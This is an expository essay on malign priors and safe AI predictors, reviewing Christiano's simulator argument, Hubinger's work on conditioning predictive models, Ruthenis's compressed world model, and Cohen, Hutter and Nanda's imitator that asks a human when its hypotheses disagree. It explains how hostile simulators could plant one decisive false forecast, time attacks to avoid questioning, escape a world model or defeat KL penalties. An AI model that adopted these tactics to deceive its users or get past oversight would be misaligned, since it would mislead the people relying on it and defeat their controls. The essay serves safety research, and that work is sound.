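Training can also succeed completely and still produce a predictor that gives a lot of weight to simulators. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* replies that users could ask the predictor how it explains its data, and its answer would include the malicious agent running the simulation. The paper adds that the predictor would also predict harm from that agent, which would make the guardrail withhold more answers.

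The first reply improves on the universal prior, whose hypotheses are programs that nobody could read. The second may fail because the guardrail checks whether an answer will lead to harm, and simulators control what happens in their simulation. As with Matolcsi's oracle, they could show a world in which a harmful choice, such as switching on a new AI, goes well. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it measures danger by the exact Bayesian probabilities, which the simulators would already have influenced.

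The predictor's influence on events raises the older problem of self-fulfilling forecasts. If several forecasts would each come true if published, the code around the predictor chooses one by explicit rules that people can check. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* points out that this moves the ambiguity from the predictor to that code.

LawZero is still developing the system. In July, it announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

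### When the likely author is another AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, examines a further problem with predictors that output text. People could give such a predictor the beginning of a document and ask how it continues. If the document seems to be an excellent paper on AI safety, the predictor has to guess who wrote it, and the most likely author may be an AI.

Suppose the predictor starts with a 10% probability that an AI wrote a paper with this title and date. An AI would produce a paper this good once in 100 attempts and a human once in 10,000. Given the paper's quality, the probability that an AI wrote it is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.00009), or 92%. This probability rises as people ask for better work. If that AI wants to manipulate its readers, an accurate continuation will manipulate them too, even though the predictor has no goals.

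Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a situation in which an AI author is less likely, such as the past or a world where AI development has stopped. If the description reduces the initial probability of an AI author from 10% to 0.1%, the final probability falls from 92% to 9%. They also recommend asking only for work that a capable human could have done, which limits how useful the predictor can be.

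Scientist AI is less exposed because it estimates whether a statement is true instead of writing what an author would have written. But AI systems will have written some of its training data, and it will have to infer their motives as it infers the driver's.

### A readable model made by compression

In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) proposes a world model that people could read and use without any AI agent attached. It would need to contain enough knowledge to help with problems such as making human brains more capable or understanding neural networks.

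People understand complicated things by breaking them into parts. They think of a body as organs and of organs as cells, and each step is simple enough to hold in mind. Ruthenis takes this as evidence that the world itself has this layered structure. The shortest description of a large dataset would state each shared fact only once, at the highest level where it applies, so a strong enough compression program should find the structure by itself.

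Ruthenis would keep the model readable by measuring its length in a language people know, such as Python. If another language suits the world better, the program would first have to define that language in Python, and the shortest definition should consist of simple steps. A neural network would be a very long definition because each weight adds to its length. Ruthenis expects that reading the model would be like studying a huge piece of software while learning new physics from a textbook.

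Ruthenis thinks this could take three to five years, though much of the plan is undeveloped. The method needs many examples of the same kind of object to learn what that object is, but it has to recognise the object to collect the examples, and he has only preliminary ideas for solving this. One commenter thought the plan would require a revolution in program induction, the field that tries to infer programs from data. Another cited Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis answered that Wikipedia is complex too, but people can read one article at a time. This is a fair reply, because the theorem only sets a minimum for the predictor's total length.

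Christiano's argument also applies to a search for the shortest description of the data, because the shortest program might simulate a universe with inhabitants. Inspecting the model for them might not be safe, since they could have prepared something to manipulate whoever reads it. Ruthenis lists this danger, but hopes that a good model would summarise such a universe without simulating it, much as mathematicians write sin *x* instead of adding up its infinite series.

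#### Can this model be free of agents?

One commenter saw a fundamental problem with the proposal, arguing that agents shape so much of the world that predicting it means modeling them, and that some modeled agents may act on the guess that they are in a simulation. Ruthenis agreed that agents escaping from the model were a main danger and offered three answers.

The first was that an escape would be a modeling error, since real people can't get out of a physics simulation. A compression program good enough to fix its other errors should fix this one too. The commenter replied that some real people already have plans for what to do if they are in a simulation, so an accurate model of them would include their attempts to influence whoever is running the simulation.

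Another answer was to ban agents from the model once researchers know their "type signature", the formal features that mark something as an agent. The commenter thought researchers might find one, but thought that removing everything that matched it would make the model extremely unreliable. Existing tests of agency don't provide such a signature, and their results depend on choices the tester makes.

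Ruthenis also argued that an agent inside a system doesn't make the whole system an agent. If a sealed box contains an agent but its display shows only proofs that a separate program has checked, people outside have a machine that produces proofs. With this argument, Ruthenis defends the claim that the system isn't an agent but gives up the claim that it contains none.

His third answer was to train the model only on data without agents. Data from physics and biology might be enough for someone who wants to enhance human intelligence. The commenter objected that agents are part of physics and biology, and that people decide which observations to record.

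Suppose half of all drug trials succeed, but 90% of the published ones do, because journals prefer successes. A compression program that uses only the true success rate needs 1 bit to store each published result. One that accounts for this selection needs about 0.47 bits per result, which saves about 530 bits over 1,000 published trials. It needs only the published success rate to do this, so it doesn't have to model an agent. But if editors' preferences vary with the subject and the year, the program can save more by modeling the editors. Ruthenis has considered adding artificial data to hide such traces, and thinks this might just about work for mathematics, but probably not for physics or biology.

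### Experiments with missing data

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can work out facts not stated in their training text. In one experiment, they trained a model further on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. Three such distances are enough to locate the city. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning.

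In other experiments, models fine-tuned only on the results of single coin flips could report whether a coin was biased, and models fine-tuned only on inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could write its definition and calculate its inverse. Their performance was unreliable, especially for smaller models learning complex structures. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than the models of 2026.

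For a world model trained on physics and biology, the equivalent of the distances would be traces people leave in the records, such as what they chose to measure and when they stopped. The network that estimated chess players' skill learned to do so from their moves alone.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (October 2026) reports that training models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on such reactions changed how much they expected bad treatment and how often they answered "I don't know". Someone who deletes every statement of a belief from the data may therefore also have to delete the reactions of people who hold it.

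Filtering can work when the subject is narrow. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about such threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Filtering didn't measurably reduce the models' other abilities.

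The filtered models could still use the dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt or let them search for it. A world model trained without data about people would have the same weakness, because it would get information about people from its users' questions.

The two main experiments differ in how much evidence remained. Treutlein and colleagues removed one fact but left plenty of data that depended on it, while O'Brien and colleagues removed a whole subject that other documents rarely depend on. Information about people is more like the unnamed city, since what people want and notice affects almost every document and most scientific records. A filter might keep a model from learning much about individual people or how to persuade them, but it probably couldn't hide that somebody had made the measurements.

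### Does learning require curiosity?

Another commenter on the standalone world model argued that only an agent could build a good one, because there is no end to what one could learn. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts could learn more about them than anyone ever has, even whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases. The commenter thought a learner has to want something in order to decide that this matters less than cancer, because wanting something makes some information more valuable than the rest.

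Ruthenis answered that people could make this choice when they select the training data. He added that a world model doesn't need to store every idea in advance. Most people have never thought about a triangular light bulb but can easily imagine one. In the same way, an operator who understood the model could combine its concepts into a new invention, and any goals involved would be the operator's.

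As a partial substitute for curiosity in Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network to propose experiments, favouring those likely to reveal the most about which theories are true. But an experiment on shirts could provide as much information as one on tumours, so people would still have to choose the subject. They could do that for a few hundred experiments a year, but if the system proposed millions, they would have to leave most of the choices to a program that had some measure of what is worth knowing.

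## Keeping the agents in and limiting their influence

A designer can also leave hostile hypotheses in the world model and limit the damage they do. Bayes' rule already limits this damage somewhat, because simulators who push a forecast away from the truth lose some influence over later forecasts.

### What each wrong forecast costs

Solomonoff's main theorem limits the universal prior's total error. For data with no randomness, Rathmanner and Hutter write the limit as

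$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \big|1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big| \;\le\; K \ln 2$$

where $M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the predictor gave to the bit that came next, and $K$ is the description length of the true process. A predictor that gave the correct bit 30% makes an error of 0.7. If the true account of the lamp-post footage takes 700 bits, all the errors add up to at most 485, however long the camera runs. For random processes, the theorem limits the expected sum of the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones to $K \ln 2$ plus a constant.

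Simulators may start ahead of the true hypothesis because they save bits on the pointer. Suppose their lead is 20 bits, so their program has about a million times the weight of the true one. Different kinds of wrong forecast use up this lead at different rates:

| What the simulators forecast | Average cost | Forecasts that use up the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for something that happens | All their weight | 1 |
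| 1% for something that is certain | 6.6 bits | 3 |
| 50% for something that is certain | 1 bit | 20 |
| 60% heads for a fair coin | 0.03 bits | About 680 |
| A falsehood that no data ever contradict | Nothing | No limit |

Small distortions reduce the simulators' lead by less, relative to their size, than large ones do. If the simulators forecast 55% heads instead of 60%, they can do so about 2,760 times before they lose their lead. Each distortion is half as large, but they can make four times as many, so their total influence doubles.

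### When one mistake is enough

The theorem limits the sum of the errors, but not their timing or consequences. On the morning when the city decides whether to switch on the new AI, the simulators can give up all their weight to make one false forecast. At that point the predictor still favours their program by a million to one, so the city acts on what the simulators want it to believe, and this counts as only one error out of a possible 485.

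A reviewer of Xu's essay argued that simulators can't keep any influence if the predictor sees enough data before anyone asks it for a forecast. Christiano replied that this doesn't help with important decisions that nobody gets feedback on. He agreed that a malign prior wouldn't matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

A long record of good forecasts is only limited reassurance. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* studies how much error can remain after the predictor has seen some data. The bounds contain terms beyond the description length of the true process given those data, because Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error only on average, and the remaining error is small for most sequences but not for all.

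Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* also disagreed about whether to trust the error bounds. One trusted them even for a practical version of the universal prior that runs only programs below a certain length and running time. Another replied that a program with goals can wait any length of time before making a false prediction, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for an essay explaining how the bounds rule this out.

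### Asking a human when the hypotheses disagree

An AI could avoid the irreversible mistake by asking somebody before it acts on a disputed forecast. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an AI that does this while it learns to imitate a human. (Cohen also led the work on the sealed-room agent.) Its hypotheses are policies the human might be following, and some of them may contain simulators. At each step, the imitator does the following:

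1. Rank the hypotheses by their current weight, which depends only on actions the human chose.
2. Keep every hypothesis whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. For each possible action, take the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.
4. Pick an action with those probabilities. If they add up to less than one, use the leftover probability to ask the human to choose.

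Suppose the imitator is learning to operate the traffic signal at the lamp-post crossing, and two hypotheses are left. They have agreed for months, so it has rarely needed to ask. Then one morning they differ:

| | Red | Green | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis | 90% | 10% | |
| Simulators' hypothesis | 20% | 80% | |
| What the imitator does | 20% | 10% | 70% |

When the imitator asks, the human picks green 10% of the time, so the light turns green with probability 10% + 70% × 10% = 17%, not the 80% that the simulators wanted. As long as the true hypothesis is among those left, no action can be more than twice as likely at any step as it would be with the human in charge, so an action the human would never take has zero probability.

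Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried this on an imaginary travel agency, where an employee picks restaurants for three fussy clients. She answers four yes-or-no questions about each restaurant, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, she says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 hypotheses about her. A client leaves if the restaurants give strong evidence that somebody is using the wrong probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left. Only about 12,300 steps in each run involve a request from a client, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those. The experiment included no hostile hypotheses, so it is better evidence about how often the imitator asks for help than about safety.

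#### What the theorems guarantee

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true hypothesis, $\theta_t$ the probability that the imitator asks at step $t$, and $|A|$ the number of possible actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

$$\Pr(\text{the true hypothesis always stays in the set}) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \theta_t^3 \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

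The sum of cubes is finite, so questions become rarer over time, though they may never stop. The main theorem shows that if a bad event would be extremely unlikely with the human acting the whole time, it is also unlikely with the imitator acting. The bound on its probability with the imitator goes to zero as its probability with the human does. Earlier theory on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. This theorem also covers environments that never restart.

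These bounds are very loose. The travel agency used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ and 17 possible actions, so the limit on the sum of cubes is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, while the imitator asked 487 times. With the same figures, the theorem about bad events gives a limit below 100% only if the human's probability is less than about one in 10 to the power of 26 quadrillion. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether better bounds are possible.

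The guarantees also depend on three assumptions. The true hypothesis must be in the set, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic, because no computer model matches a person exactly. The surroundings must respond the same way whether the human or the imitator chose an action. And the designer must set $\alpha$ well below $w$, even though nobody knows $w$ in advance.

In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Cohen's online summary of the work, Koen Holtman showed what happens if $\alpha$ is too large. Suppose there are ten billion equally likely hypotheses, and all but the true one imitate the human until the same moment, then choose to kill the human. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the imitator keeps only 10,000 hypotheses, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If it isn't, the hypotheses that were kept all agree, so the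 imitator kills the human without asking what to do. Afterwards it does ask, but the dead human does nothing, and the imitator eventually concludes that the human always intended to die. With $\alpha$ below $10^{-10}$, it would keep every hypothesis and ask in time.

### How many questions would it need?

Christiano responded to the summary with a hard case. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and 1,000 decisions. On most decisions, one false hypothesis disagrees with all the others. On one decision, the 999 false hypotheses agree on a catastrophic action and only the true one disagrees. The split is one hypothesis against the rest each time, so the imitator has to ask about nearly every decision. If it followed the majority instead, it would make at most ten mistakes, since each would eliminate at least half the remaining weight, but one of those mistakes would be catastrophic.

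The number of questions can therefore grow in proportion to $1/w$, whereas the total error of an ordinary Bayesian predictor grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. Christiano thought it wouldn't be surprising if a model a trillion bits long needed 100 more bits than a hostile rival. In that case, the number of questions could be proportional to $2^{100}$, which would make the method useless.

Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought it unrealistic. He expected a typical early observation to rule out at least half of the hypotheses ranked above the truth, so the true hypothesis would gain weight quickly. After that, the number of questions would depend on the hostile hypotheses' weight relative to the true one's. A single hostile hypothesis takes only one question to expose, even if it has a billion times the weight of the truth. Christiano replied that if a hostile program is 100 bits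 shorter than the true one, padding it with useless bits produces about $2^{100}$ variants, all still shorter than the true one.

They also disagreed about whether hostile hypotheses would spread out their attacks. Spreading them out would exhaust the human's patience, but Cohen pointed out that this helps the hostile hypotheses as a group, not the one that exposes itself by attacking. He expected many to attack at the same few important moments, so one question could expose them together. Christiano thought a competent attacker would avoid crowded moments because the imitator would be most likely to ask then. Cohen answered that the imitator doesn't have to guess when an attack is coming, because disagreement among the hypotheses triggers the question.

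Kosoy proposed a method that needs fewer questions if the designer can limit the weight of the hostile hypotheses. It assumes that every hypothesis makes definite predictions and that each question has two possible answers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most prior weight that all the hostile hypotheses can have together, and $\delta$ the least that the true one can have. The AI gives an answer if the surviving hypotheses that support it outweigh the others by more than $\varepsilon$, or if no others survive. Otherwise it asks. When the lead is larger than $\varepsilon$, the same answer would win without the hostile hypotheses. The number of questions is roughly

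$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1/1,000 and $\delta$ is 1/100,000, that is about 110 questions. Christiano agreed that this settles the matter for humans who behave predictably. For humans who sometimes act at random, he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of $\varepsilon/\delta$, which would be 10,000 here. He still thought $\varepsilon/\delta$ might be $2^{100}$ or more.

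### First close the gap, then act cautiously

In an earlier comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Kosoy divided the problem into two parts. Designers first have to make the weight of the true hypothesis comparable to that of the malign ones. Then they have to make the AI act well despite the remaining doubt. Her short reference to the AI's source code serves the first aim, and her limits on learning a teacher's goals serve the second.

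Replies to her comment linked the cautious part to KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner must either answer accurately or output "I don't know", and theorists study how often it has to do the latter. Kosoy saw the same principle in an AI that avoids relying on uncertain guesses about what people want.

Christiano has noted that cautious methods fail once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so these methods can work only if the true hypothesis is no more than about 30 bits behind the malign ones.

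In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggested closing the gap with a prior in two parts. The first part weights possible laws of physics, favouring those that short programs can describe. The second weights possible rules for connecting the physics to the AI's data, favouring rules that are easy to compute even if they take many bits to describe. Simulators would then gain little from a shorter rule.

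Christiano had considered something similar. He worried about a giant universe that runs every useful computation and leaves the connecting rule to pick out the right one. Kosoy answered that such a complicated rule would still have very little weight. Christiano remained wary of any plan to write down the right prior, because an attacker might exploit whatever the designers got wrong. He preferred to build a predictor that accounts for whatever the simulators notice, including that some decisions matter more than others.

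### From ideal hypotheses to neural networks

The imitator compares a huge number of hypotheses, but ordinary training produces one neural network. Hubinger objected that developers will use ordinary training because it needs less compute, and that the network it finds may be hostile even if the set of hypotheses contains a better one. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking a human when their outputs differ. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, so matching outputs are weak evidence that they are correct. Cohen accepted this criticism and said he had solved the problem only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

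Asking also takes time. Christiano wondered whether many well-behaved AI systems might all stop to ask at the same moment, just when people depend on them. Kosoy noted that comparing answers doesn't protect against a program that attacks through the physical side effects of running it. She thought homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, was the best available defence.

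Another commenter doubted that people would settle for imitation, since an imitator can't do much better than the person it copies. If other methods produce superhuman AI, developers will have a strong incentive to use those instead.

### Is imitation safe without the questions?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced imitator is unlikely to cause human extinction, even if it never asks for help. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would use such control to let everyone die. An imitator that did both would be imitating humans very poorly, which an advanced imitator should not do. One critic replied that nobody has ever had the chance to take total control, so there are no data on what people would do with it.

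This argument alone doesn't deal with simulators, who imitate perfectly until they choose to stop. Cohen and Hutter respond by repeating Cohen's earlier argument that a program could pick out important data streams without containing any simulators, and should be simpler than one with simulators. They add that both programs have to specify which system produced the data, so the simulators gain no advantage from that requirement.

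They also argue that if the hypothesis with simulators were simpler, people should believe it about their own world too, a view Wyeth has partly given up. Cohen and Hutter give no new estimate of the number of bits, so the dispute over program lengths remains open.

They also consider a hostile agent that arises inside a neural network and imitates people only so that training won't change it. During training, its only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. That job requires no intelligence, so training should replace the agent with a fixed "yes", much as Christiano hoped would happen in the smallest circuit. They acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

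An imitator can become less safe when developers use it to restrain another AI. Developers often train language models by rewarding good answers and penalising the model for straying too far from an imitator of human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty doesn't reliably control the model if the imitator is a Bayesian predictor.

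The penalty can fail because the imitator, like any Bayesian mixture, predicts almost as well as each hypothesis to which it gives reasonable weight. Suppose it gives a weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that the human will do whatever earns the most reward. Even if a model follows this hypothesis forever, it departs from the imitator by at most 20 bits in total. If the penalty for 20 bits is smaller than the extra reward, the model will do whatever earns the most reward, even if the human never would.

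Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator that asks for help would provide the restraint, because it gives an action a low probability if any hypothesis it keeps does. Nobody can yet run that imitator at a useful scale, so developers would have to approximate it.
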